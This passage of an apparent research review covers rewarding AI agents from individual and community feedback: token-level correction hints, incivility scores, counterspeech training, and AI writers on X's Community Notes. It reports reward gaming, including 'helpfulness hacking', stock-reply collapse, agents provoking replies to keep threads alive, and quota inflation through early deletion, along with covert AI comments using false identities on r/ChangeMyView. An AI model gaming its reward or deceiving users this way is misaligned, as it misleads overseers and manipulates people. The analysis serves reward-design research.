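If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint. Suppose the students' agent writes "Joost still hasn't uploaded his data", and Marit answers that it shouldn't single people out. The hint might be "Don't name individuals in reminders". The system adds this hint to the original conversation and asks the same model how likely it now finds each possible token. The model with the hint becomes a teacher for the model without it. For a possible token v, in conversation s with hint h, the training signal is:

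A(v) = w(v) × clip(log π(v | s, h) − log π(v | s), −1, 1)

The difference between the logarithms is positive if the hint makes the token more likely and negative if the hint makes it less likely. Clipping the difference to between −1 and 1 prevents one correction from causing an extreme update. The weight w(v) gives more influence to tokens that the model was already likely to choose. In the main experiments, the system did this calculation for the model's four most likely tokens at each position.

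For example, the hint might reduce the probability of starting with "Joost" from 0.6 to 0.05 and raise the probability of "Someone" from 0.1 to 0.5. The differences in log probability are about −2.5 and +1.6, and clipping limits them to −1 and +1. Training then makes "Joost" less likely and "Someone" more likely in similar conversations, even without the hint. A plain score of −1 would have made every token in the message less likely, including the harmless ones.

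A bad hint could change the model's behavior in strange ways, so the judge writes up to three hints and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. Most replies contain no correction, so the final update adds the token-level signal to the ordinary score.

Wang and colleagues tested personal learning only with simulated users, on school maths problems. A larger language model played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted the sessions needed for the agent's first response to suit the user three times in a row. When all three users trained one shared model, learning from both scores and corrections took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for corrections alone. Two systems that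 stored memories and left the weights unchanged took 14.5 and 14.9.

When each user trained a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions and both memory systems took 15.1. The combined method's advantage over memory therefore depended on users sharing a model. This is only limited evidence that it would help groups, because the three users asked for different kinds of work and the model could satisfy one without disappointing the others. The simulation also measured their satisfaction by simple features, such as bold text, a length of at least 100 tokens or phrases like "well done!". Real users may change their minds, contradict themselves or give no reason for their displeasure.

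Cursor has since used a similar teaching method for a commercial model. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained its May 2026 model by inserting short hints where the model could have done better. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for instance, the hint listed the available ones. Cursor created these hints during its own training, so its results don't show that corrections from live users work equally well.

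*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines fast and slow learning. When an agent fails, another language model writes a general rule, such as checking a file path before reading the file, and later prompts include it. The system updates the model's weights only when the user has gone to bed, has been away from the keyboard for 30 minutes or is in a scheduled meeting. It discards training data from before the latest rules so that it doesn't penalize the model for mistakes the rules have already corrected. On tests covering 44 simulated workdays, the full system raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 21.4% to 40.6%. Automatic checks, rather than users, supplied the feedback in these tests. A busy international forum might never be idle long enough for the weight updates.

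### What carries over to a group

The students' agent would get less than one heart for its 420 messages if its users gave them at the rate Meta AI's users did. Five classmates would probably react more often, but even Cobot's response rate of one in twenty would produce only 21 reactions. Cursor's methods depend on combining reactions from far more people than a single group has. Written corrections look more promising because each one contains more information.

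In a group, however, the next message may not be about the agent. If Tom writes "no, that's wrong" after the agent posts a summary, he may be answering something Joost said earlier. OpenClaw-RL's judge would have to determine whom he was answering before assigning a score. A wrong guess would do more damage when the system learns from 21 reactions than when it learns from millions. Wang and colleagues also warn that malicious corrections could poison a model and that its weights could retain private information. Both risks grow when several people share the agent, since one member's feedback changes how it responds to the others.

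Several of the precautions need much less data. The operator can test a new version before releasing it, watch for sudden changes in behaviour, and make sure that failed or avoided tasks still count. A/B tests are harder to run in group projects. Cursor and Meta can give two strangers different versions, but students in a group all read the same messages, so a fair test would have to randomly assign a version to each whole group. It would need many groups to detect improvements as small as Composer's.

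The delay before feedback also differs. Composer usually received feedback from its user within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would make the training more like learning in a real group. Their published measures and Meta's hearts still concern individual sessions, so, like Cobot's rewards, they leave out the effect on everyone else in a group.

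## Can civility or group success serve as a reward, and can an agent change them?

Each hug for Cobot, accepted edit in Cursor and heart for Meta AI came from one person. To reward an agent for its effect on everyone else, its operator must score a community outcome, such as the civility of a thread or the completion of a project.

Researchers have built a numerical score for conversations on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, and have trained a language model on forecasts of that score. Training on forecasts does not show whether an agent can change real outcomes. In two large experiments, agents that did not learn had no detectable effect on the main outcomes.

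### Scoring the conversation that follows a reply

The simplest measure of a thread's incivility is the percentage of rude comments. By that measure, a thread with one rude comment and nothing else is as bad as a thread with five rude comments from five people. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2024), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, wanted a score that also reflected how many comments there were and how many people wrote them. They looked at replies to hateful comments on Reddit and scored everything that people posted beneath each reply:

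S(r) = αU(r) − (1 − α)C(r)

U(r) = Σᵢ √uᵢ and C(r) = Σᵢ √cᵢ

Here r is the reply, uᵢ is the number of uncivil comments that user i posts after it, and cᵢ is the number of civil ones. A comment counts as uncivil if any of three automatic classifiers flags it. The researchers set α to 0.8, which gives uncivil behaviour four times the weight of civil behaviour. Because of the square root, each further comment from the same person adds less to the score.

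Suppose a reply gets four civil comments from four different people, and four uncivil comments. If one person wrote all the uncivil comments, U is 2 and the score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If four people wrote one uncivil comment each, U is 4 and the score is 2.4. A reply that nobody answers scores 0.

To check the score, two assistants read 240 pairs of conversations and decided which conversation in each pair was more uncivil. They agreed on 194 pairs. The score matched their choice on 94.3% of those, compared with 88.7% for the percentage of uncivil comments. These figures leave out the 46 pairs on which the assistants disagreed, which were probably harder.

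In *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2025) found that adding credit for prosocial behaviour, such as empathy and politeness, made almost no difference to how well their score agreed with human judges. Hostile behaviour alone gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the best combination with prosocial behaviour gave 0.68. The researchers chose the settings on the same 240 pairs they used for this comparison, so both figures are probably a little high.

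The same study found that people came back to a conversation more often after receiving a hostile post than after a friendly one. An agent rewarded for keeping a thread active could therefore learn to provoke people.

The scores also rank silence between a civil response and an uncivil one. Yu, Blanco and Hong labelled the quarter of replies with the highest scores "high incivility", the lowest quarter "low" and the rest "medium". With their cut-offs, a single uncivil comment is enough for "high" and a single civil one is enough for "low". In the later dataset, 92% of the "medium" replies had received no answer. A reply that ends an argument therefore scores worse than one that draws a polite response, although a moderator might prefer the first. The score also can't detect people who have left, so the students' chat would look very civil if Tom muted it and the other four went on thanking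 each other.

### Forecasting the outcome from two comments

An agent would learn slowly if it had to wait for each conversation to finish. Instead, a classifier can read a hateful comment and the reply to it, and predict how uncivil the following conversation will be before anyone responds. Yu, Blanco and Hong trained such a classifier by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model, on part of a collection of 34,115 replies from 39 subreddits.

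They measured its performance by F1, which combines how often its labels are right with how many cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Always guessing "medium" gave an F1 of 0.32. The best classifier reached 0.52, but it found only 23% of the replies that led to low incivility. It did better when it only had to separate extreme cases, with an F1 of 0.75 for the top and bottom 5% of replies and 0.66 for the top and bottom 20%.

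The later study did no better, with a best F1 of 0.51 on its own data. GPT-4o, a much larger model that the researchers prompted but did not train for the task, reached 0.42 at most. More recent models may do better, but part of the difficulty is that what happens after a reply also depends on who reads it, their mood and what they have said to each other before, and the two comments contain little of this. In one of the classifier's errors, somebody politely pointed to a subreddit rule and a very uncivil conversation followed.

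A classifier that forecasts incivility well may also be a poor reward. Conversations tended to be more uncivil after replies with more negations, question marks and uses of "you". The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, since the most heated arguments may attract both these features and incivility. A classifier can still predict well from this pattern, but an agent rewarded by that classifier may learn to avoid the word "you" even where doing so has no effect on anyone.

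### Training a model on the forecasts

*Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) used forecasts of this kind to train Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, to write counterspeech, or replies that challenge hate speech. In each training step, the model read a hateful Reddit comment and wrote a reply. A classifier then predicted the outcome and assigned the reward. The researchers tried two outcomes, with a separate classifier and training run for each.

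| Reward | Incivility of the conversation | What the hateful user does next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | Returns with a non-hateful comment |
| 1 | Medium | Stays away |
| 0 | High | Returns with a hateful comment |

The training used PPO with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

R = r − β × KL

Here r is the reward from the table. KL measures how much the probabilities of the trained model differ from those of the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. β started at 0.1, so a reply with a reward of 2 and a KL of 5 would get a final reward of 1.5. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange text that the classifier happened to score highly.

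The researchers did not post the replies in real forum conversations during training or evaluation because they considered it difficult and arguably unethical. They evaluated the results with the same classifiers that had supplied the reward. The table shows how often these classifiers predicted the best outcome on 2,843 test cases.

| Source of the reply | Low incivility | Non-hateful return |
|---|---|---|
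| Original model | 23% | 18% |
| Prompt that asks for a civil outcome | 54% | 49% |
| Same prompt, best of 10 replies according to the civility classifier | 86% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, civility reward | 77% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning, return reward | 67% | 62% |
| Replies written by crowdworkers | 27% | 37% |

Reinforcement learning clearly raised the predicted outcomes. The average civility reward, calculated from the study's counts, rose from about 1.13 to 1.68 out of 2. But asking the model for a civil outcome achieved more than half of the gain in low incivility, and choosing the best of ten replies beat reinforcement learning on that measure without changing the weights. The model trained to bring hateful users back politely was worse at it than the model trained for civility, and Hong and colleagues don't explain why.

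These percentages depend on a weak civility classifier. On real conversations, it had an F1 of 0.46 and labelled 48% correctly, while always guessing "medium" would have been right 49% of the time. Its predictions of low incivility were right about a third of the time. The researchers defend using it to compare replies, citing the F1 of 0.66 to 0.75 in the earlier study. But those figures came from comparisons between the extremes, and the trained model's replies may not differ from each other that much. The model's replies also differ in style from the human replies used to train the classifier.

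Human raters ranked three of the methods in the opposite order from the civility classifier. Two graduate assistants read 50 replies from each method and judged whether each reply was likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation. They rated as effective 54% of the best-of-ten replies, 72% of the reinforcement learning replies, and 80% of the replies from a model trained to imitate counterspeech by experts and language models. The classifier had given the imitation model only 23%. The sample was small and the raters initially agreed on effectiveness only 64% of the time, so the gap between 72% and 80% is weak evidence of a real difference. The reversed ranking is still a reason to distrust the classifier as a reward.

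Many of the best-of-ten replies were essays, letters or scripts for several speakers, which the raters considered unsuitable for social media but the classifier evidently did not penalise. In another run, the researchers first trained the model to imitate crowdworkers' replies and then applied the civility reward. The resulting replies had so little variety that the ratio of distinct words to total words rounded to zero. The model had probably settled on a few stock replies. Because the classifier scored each reply separately, repetition did not lower the reward. Users of a live forum would soon recognise the repeated replies and react to them differently.

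### Talking to people who had posted toxic comments

The counterspeech study shows that training can raise a predicted outcome. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot change people's actual behavior. The researchers worked with seven subreddits of 464,000 to 37 million members from August 2023 to April 2024. The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and did not learn during the experiment.

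Users qualified if moderators or their software had removed one of their comments and an automatic classifier also rated it as toxic. The researchers invited 7,393 such users to a private conversation, and 893 agreed. They randomly assigned 553 of these people to a chatbot and 340 to a control group that received no further messages.

In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. One version had no particular style, another told stories, and a third explained the community's norms. Many people became defensive or found the bot condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the bots more casual and had them open with a broader question, either about what makes online conversations productive or about something the person wasn't proud of. Fewer people accepted the new invitation (9%, down from 20%), but the share of conversations with some self-reflection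 rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. Some users thanked the bot for its advice or said they would try to be less toxic.

The researchers compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They found that the chatbots had no significant effect on average toxicity, the proportion of toxic comments or the amount of activity. The chatbots also didn't significantly affect whether moderators removed another comment or, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account.

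The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the first wave, a chatbot lowered the chance of another removed comment by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 13.2 points to a rise of 8.4. In the second wave, it raised the chance by an estimated 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.0 to a rise of 8.5. Both intervals include a fall of five points, which would interest most moderators. The analysis also counted people who never answered the chatbot's first question as treated, which would dilute any effect on those who did.

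The most useful finding for reward design is that people who reflected on their behaviour when talking to the bot did not improve more than people who didn't. Foote and colleagues suggest that some wanted to look good, and that others meant what they said but found it hard to change. People with a more toxic history were also more likely to be hostile to the bot, so the pleasant conversations may have been mostly with users who had little to improve. An agent rewarded for expressions of remorse would have learned a lot from the second wave, including how to choose people who were likely to apologise, but this would not necessarily have made the subreddits more civil.

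### Consent and the r/ChangeMyView experiment

Foote and colleagues asked the moderators of 58 subreddits for permission before settling on seven, and then asked each user. The experiment therefore included only the 12% of users who were willing to talk to a bot about their behaviour.

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided that limit by secretly posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. In this subreddit, people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. In some comments, the AI claimed a false identity, such as a sexual assault survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

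After the researchers told the moderators about the experiment, the moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university. A university ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

Users of r/ChangeMyView award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to an unpublished draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate, though nobody has reviewed this result independently. Deltas are appealing as a reward because users give them deliberately and for what the community exists to do. But a user persuaded by an invented story of assault gives the same delta as one persuaded by a sound argument, so training an agent on deltas would not favor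 sound arguments.

Consent is harder to get when an agent learns in a public thread than in a private chat, where one person can agree or refuse. Everyone who reads the agent's message in a thread becomes part of the test, including people who arrive the next day. Moderators can agree on a community's behalf and post a notice, but that is weaker than individual consent. A learning agent also has no natural end date at which the researchers could explain what they did.

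### Groups that gave money to charity

Smaller groups with a defined task make consent and measurement easier. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies with 879 paid participants. Groups of three divided a budget among charities, and their decisions affected how the researchers donated $7,200. Each group did this three times, with different charities and a different type of facilitation each time, in random order. Members chose a split individually, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then chose again.

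The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Only the second study, with 675 people in 225 groups, included rounds with no facilitator. In its other rounds, a Gemini facilitator either summarised the discussion or watched for problems such as hasty agreement and responded with questions.

Success meant that members agreed more after the discussion than before it. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 by rescaling Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the differences between members' choices with the differences expected by chance. Groups had an incentive to agree because the final donations gave more weight to groups that did.

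The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, although the estimates were slightly positive. There was little room for improvement, since the median score after the first round's discussion was already 91.1. The second study also ended with fewer groups than planned. For a comparison of the same groups under two conditions, the researchers used this formula for the number of groups:

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

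Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, measured in standard deviations of the difference between conditions. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed effects, and are about 2.24 and 0.84 for the second study. With d = 0.19, the formula gives 264 groups, but only 225 completed the study. The smallest effect that 225 groups could reliably detect was about 0.21, which is still small.

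Most participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many said that having one made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't support this. The average number of messages from the three members fell from 15.0 to 14.0 under both facilitators, and the imbalance between members hardly changed. A reward based on members' ratings would therefore have favoured facilitation for a benefit that the researchers couldn't find in the transcripts.

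The facilitators may also have changed where the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than in unfacilitated rounds, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The researchers think the facilitators made members' unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, so it needs to be repeated. If the effect is real, a reward for agreement would not correct it, because a group that agrees on 20% for a charity scores the same as one that agrees on 25%.

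Agreement is also an incomplete measure of a good decision. Three people can agree immediately because nobody wants an argument, and an agent rewarded for agreement might encourage this. The questioning facilitator instead intervened most often when members agreed too early or gave no reasons.

Other team tasks have a clearer end point. Liu and colleagues measured completion in three-person negotiations by whether the team reached a valid agreement, and their revised facilitator did not improve completion. The students' report could be judged by whether they handed it in on time or by the teacher's grade. A program can check the deadline, but this would also reward an agent that writes the whole report itself on the last night. The grade would reflect quality, but not whether the students learned anything or would work together again.

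### How many threads an agent would need

Suppose 20% of a forum's threads turn uncivil and an agent could reduce this to 18%. That would be worth having, since it prevents one in ten uncivil threads. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign threads to have the agent or not. A common rule of thumb gives the number of threads needed in each arm, for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

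n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average of the two rates, 0.19, and δ is the difference between them, 0.02. The result is 16 × 0.19 × 0.81 / 0.0004, or about 6,200 threads per arm.

The required number of threads grows if researchers assign whole communities instead of single threads, which they might do to stop the agent's influence from spreading between threads. Threads in the same community resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With m threads per community and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 threads per community and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so each arm needs about 12,200 threads from 244 communities.

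A learning agent can shift a little towards whichever behaviour seems to work better, without waiting for a statistically significant result. But it learns from the same noisy outcomes, so it will often shift the wrong way. Suppose one style of message leads to incivility in 18% of threads and another in 20%. The worse style will look better about a third of the time after 100 threads with each, and about one time in eight after 1,000 with each. A forum with 50 new threads a day would need 40 days to collect those 2,000 threads and compare just two styles.

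Large effects are much easier to learn from. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take only about 200 threads per arm, because the number needed shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. An agent could therefore discover fairly quickly that one of its habits regularly starts fights. The experiments on Reddit and with the charity groups give little reason to expect improvements that large from a well-behaved agent, although neither tested an agent that was learning.

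Using a classifier's forecasts as the reward can get around the shortage of data, because the classifier can score every reply immediately and gives the same reply the same score each time. This removes most of the noise but adds a bias that more data will not remove. If the classifier wrongly favours long, formal replies, training on 10,000 more scores will only make the agent's replies more consistently long and formal. Real outcomes are more useful as a check than as the reward for each message. An operator could train on forecasts, release the new version in some randomly chosen threads, and count how many turn uncivil. If the forecasts improve but the threads don't, the operator should stop using that classifier as the reward. A large forum could run this check a few times a year, but a group of five students writing one report could not.

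## What happens when a community's ratings judge AI contributions?

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, developers have been able to add AI writers, whose notes are labelled and go to the same human raters. By June 2026, one AI writer, run by X's Community Notes team, produced 52% of the notes that X displayed.

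The counterspeech model learned from a classifier's predictions of how a community would react. The AI writers on X get real reactions from thousands of people, but it is less clear whether those reactions change any model's weights.

### How the bridging score works

A rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The algorithm then looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that together explain all the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula:

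r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note n by rater u, and μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept iᵤ is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ represent viewpoints, and their product is positive when a note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't. The note intercept iₙ, which is the bridging score, is the approval that the other terms don't account for.

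The algorithm infers the factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without being told the raters' politics. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that the factors nevertheless follow political ideology closely, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

Suppose Anna has a factor of −1 and Ben a factor of +1. Both have an intercept of 0, and the overall mean is 0.5. The table shows the numbers that exactly reproduce their ratings of three notes.

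| Note | Anna's rating | Ben's rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only Anna approves | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Neither approves | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Anna's approval alone earns the note nothing, because the formula attributes it to her viewpoint.

If 100 people like Anna approve of a note and nobody like Ben has rated it, an intercept of 0.5 would explain the ratings, but so would a factor of −0.5. The algorithm chooses between them by penalising large values, and it penalises intercepts more heavily than factors. If the intercept penalty is five times as heavy, the best fit has an intercept of about 0.08 and a factor of about −0.42. The same penalty pulls the score of any note with few ratings towards zero. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the public data by the think tank R Street Institute, describes a further filter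 that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even if most are positive.

### A proposal to train on the score

Li and colleagues proposed using the bridging score as a reward, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how several types of rater with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The system would calculate the draft's expected note intercept from those predictions, and training would make drafts with a high expected intercept more likely. In the two-rater example, a draft with predicted ratings of 0.9 from Anna and 0.7 from Ben would receive a reward of 0.3, while one with predicted ratings of 1 and 0.2 would receive 0.1.

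The paper by Li and colleagues has nine authors, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X. It contains no experiment, but it lists ways the method could fail. A model might learn "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. It might also settle on one bland style that offends nobody. Li and colleagues suggest an extra reward for notes with a new style or line of research, but they don't say how to measure novelty or how much weight to give it.

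*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for a different method, which uses GRPO to train a model to predict which of two pieces of research a scientific community received better, as measured by citations. Citations don't have to come from people who disagree with each other, so a good result from predicting them is no evidence that training on a bridging score would work.

### How X ran its AI writers in June 2026

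*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as it ran from 2 to 29 June 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok language models, so they are reporting on their own product. Because the notes and ratings are public, outsiders can check many of the figures.

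A new AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, covering broken links, abuse, and whether the notes address the claim without giving opinions. After that, the number of notes it may submit depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes

Notes that have not received a verdict count only in the denominator. The quota then rises steeply with the hit rate.

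| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

If eight of the last ten verdicts on a writer's notes were "not helpful", its quota falls to two notes a day. A good record also gives access to larger feeds of candidate posts. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, which many users have asked to have checked. The largest has about 24,000, with much weaker signs of demand. Quotas and feeds steer AI writers by rewarding their developers, and a model's weights change only if a developer decides to retrain it.

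The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's Community Writer. It works in four steps:

1. A small model estimates whether a post is likely to get a helpful note from anyone. In June it discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed.
2. Two language models research the post and draft up to three notes each, or decline to write one. One is Grok 4.20. The other is CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data.
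3. Other models reject weak drafts. One of them reads the 100 most recent notes that succeeded and the 100 most recent that failed, and blocks drafts that repeat a recognisable mistake.
4. After publication, a deletion model checks the ratings every 60 seconds, starting with the third one. It counts positive and negative ratings separately for three groups of viewpoints and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. The system may also try a revised note after one hour and again after three.

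The Community Writer submitted 41% of all proposed notes and produced 52% of the helpful ones while using 22% of the ratings, so it produced about 3.8 times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Much of this advantage could come from choosing promising posts and deleting failures early, and Miller and colleagues did not control for differences between feeds. On a random 10% of posts, the system was allowed to submit a note from each model. They could have used these posts to measure the benefit of CN Grok's extra training, but they report no such comparison.

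Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human writers saw the AI note and felt no need for another. But some writers may never have seen the post.

### Does the model learn from the community?

CN Grok learned from the community in some form. Miller and colleagues write that its "specialized post-training", the training that follows a model's initial training on general text, drew on what people had previously found helpful. CN Grok could have been trained to imitate successful notes, trained on comparisons between good and bad notes, or trained by reinforcement learning with the bridging score as its reward. The paper doesn't mention reinforcement learning or describe a reward, so it doesn't show that X has put RLCF into practice.

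It also doesn't say how often the model is updated. The team paused updates to the models, code and feeds during the four weeks of measurement, which suggests that updates happen at other times, but they could be daily or twice a year. CN Grok's June results therefore come from fixed weights. The filter that reads recent successes and failures still received new examples. This in-context adaptation affected which drafts went out, not how CN Grok wrote them.

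Outside developers may find it hard to copy CN Grok's training. Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer follows the same rules as every other AI writer, but X prohibits using its API or content to train a foundation or frontier model.

### How AI notes compare with human notes

Li and Bakker, who had both also worked on the RLCF proposal, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. Using 108,169 ratings, they compared 1,614 of the AI writer's notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They did not retrain either model on the ratings.

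The AI writer had 13.1% of its notes rated helpful, compared with 18.0% for human writers, but its notes were at a disadvantage. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note also received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

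On average, individual raters scored the AI's notes higher than human notes. The advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral raters and almost the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The average therefore overstates how well the AI's notes bridged political divides.

The researchers then recalculated the bridging scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 versus 0.18. A slightly larger share of them also reached helpful status, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

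Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings. They praised the AI's sources more often but were also more likely to say that its note wasn't needed (37% versus 26%). The AI often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. The students' agent could make the same mistake in a group chat, for instance by correcting Tom when he jokes that the school's air is "basically soup".

The R Street Institute found the opposite pattern in raw success rates. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But it compared all notes on the platform, and human volunteers write about any post they like, while AI writers work from lists of posts users have already flagged. Li and Bakker's comparison on the same posts is better evidence about the quality of the writing, although it covers only one AI writer.

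### Revising a note and updating a model

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note when an experienced note writer flags a post. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. Grok then decides whether to publish a new version. In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman, who leads the product, calls this "continuous learning from community feedback".

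*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Two of the researchers, De and Saveski, had also worked on the RLCF proposal.

In the process the study describes, Grok receives a suggestion along with the post and the previous version of the note, then writes a new version. Its weights stay the same, so the suggestion has no effect on its next note about a different post. Similarly, if Marit asks the students' agent to change inches to centimetres, it can correct the draft and still use inches in the next chapter, unless it stores her request. X may also use the suggestions to train later models, as Coleman's remark implies, but the study doesn't show this.

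About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim and 21% argued about whether the post needed a note. Another 5% objected to AI writing notes at all. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. Suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating records led to smaller improvements.

The final version of a note had a significantly higher bridging score than the first, and notes that went through more versions improved more. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean. The system is most likely to replace low-scoring notes, and some of those scored low only because their first few raters were harsh. A new version would then tend to score higher even if the text were no better. Publishing some unchanged notes as if they were new versions would show how large this effect is.

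Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by humans alone. A shortage of raters explains part of the gap. A note effectively needs ten ratings to become helpful, but the median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions. Each version starts again with no ratings, and only 41% of the first version's raters rated the second. The posts may also have been harder, since about three-quarters of them had attracted no other note.

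### Not enough raters

The whole programme is short of raters. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Li and colleagues had predicted this shortage, because an AI can write notes much faster than volunteers can judge them. According to the R Street Institute, human notes received 908 ratings for every note that succeeded and AI notes received 304, including ratings of notes that failed.

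A reward based on few ratings is also noisy. In Li and Bakker's analysis, individual ratings still varied by about 0.30 after accounting for the note, the rater and the rater's viewpoint. The average of ten ratings is therefore uncertain by about 0.30/√10, or 0.10, which is as large as the AI's advantage among neutral raters.

The score also depends on how many people see a note. Because the algorithm pulls scores with few ratings towards zero, a good note on an obscure post can score lower than an average note on a popular one. A model that learned from raw scores could raise its reward by choosing popular posts, without writing better notes. Early deletion also leaves gaps in the data. If the system deletes a good note because the first three raters were unusually harsh, nobody will find out that the next seven raters would have liked it.

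A small group has too few ratings to use the bridging score. If the five students reacted 21 times to 15 of their agent's messages, the formula would have to estimate 41 numbers from 21 ratings. There would be no way to tell whether those estimates reflected a difference in viewpoint or one student's bad mood.

### Gaming the score

The quota formula already lets AI writers raise their hit rate without writing better notes, by deleting notes before they are judged not helpful. Suppose that, of a writer's last 100 notes, 14 are helpful and 6 are about to be judged not helpful. If the writer leaves the six up, they are subtracted from the 14, so its hit rate is 8% and it can post 36 notes a day. If it deletes them first, they still count in the total but are not subtracted, so its hit rate is 14% and its quota can rise to 170. X encourages deletion because it saves raters' time, but developers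 shouldn't take the resulting rise in hit rate as a sign that the notes have improved.

Training on the bridging score would create a deeper problem, because the score measures agreement rather than accuracy. People on both sides can believe the same false statement or disagree about a true one, for example when a note corrects an election rumour that one side wants to believe. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a developer's account in Agents of Influence of an AI writer for US election rumours, reports that an accurate, neutrally worded correction may still not get published. A model trained on the score could learn to avoid such subjects, even though corrections may matter most there. An operator could check for these problems by having fact-checkers review a random sample of notes, including rejected ones, and by tracking which subjects the model declines.

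Raters can also manipulate the score. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the algorithm in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* and found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and was open to manipulation. Requiring agreement makes it harder for one side to get a note approved but easier for that side to block one. In the two-rater example, Ben alone can reduce a note's score from 0.5 to 0. At present, a group that coordinates its ratings affects the notes it rates. If those ratings also trained the model, the group could influence what the model writes about the same subject on posts none of its members has seen.

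## How can individual and community feedback be combined in one reward?

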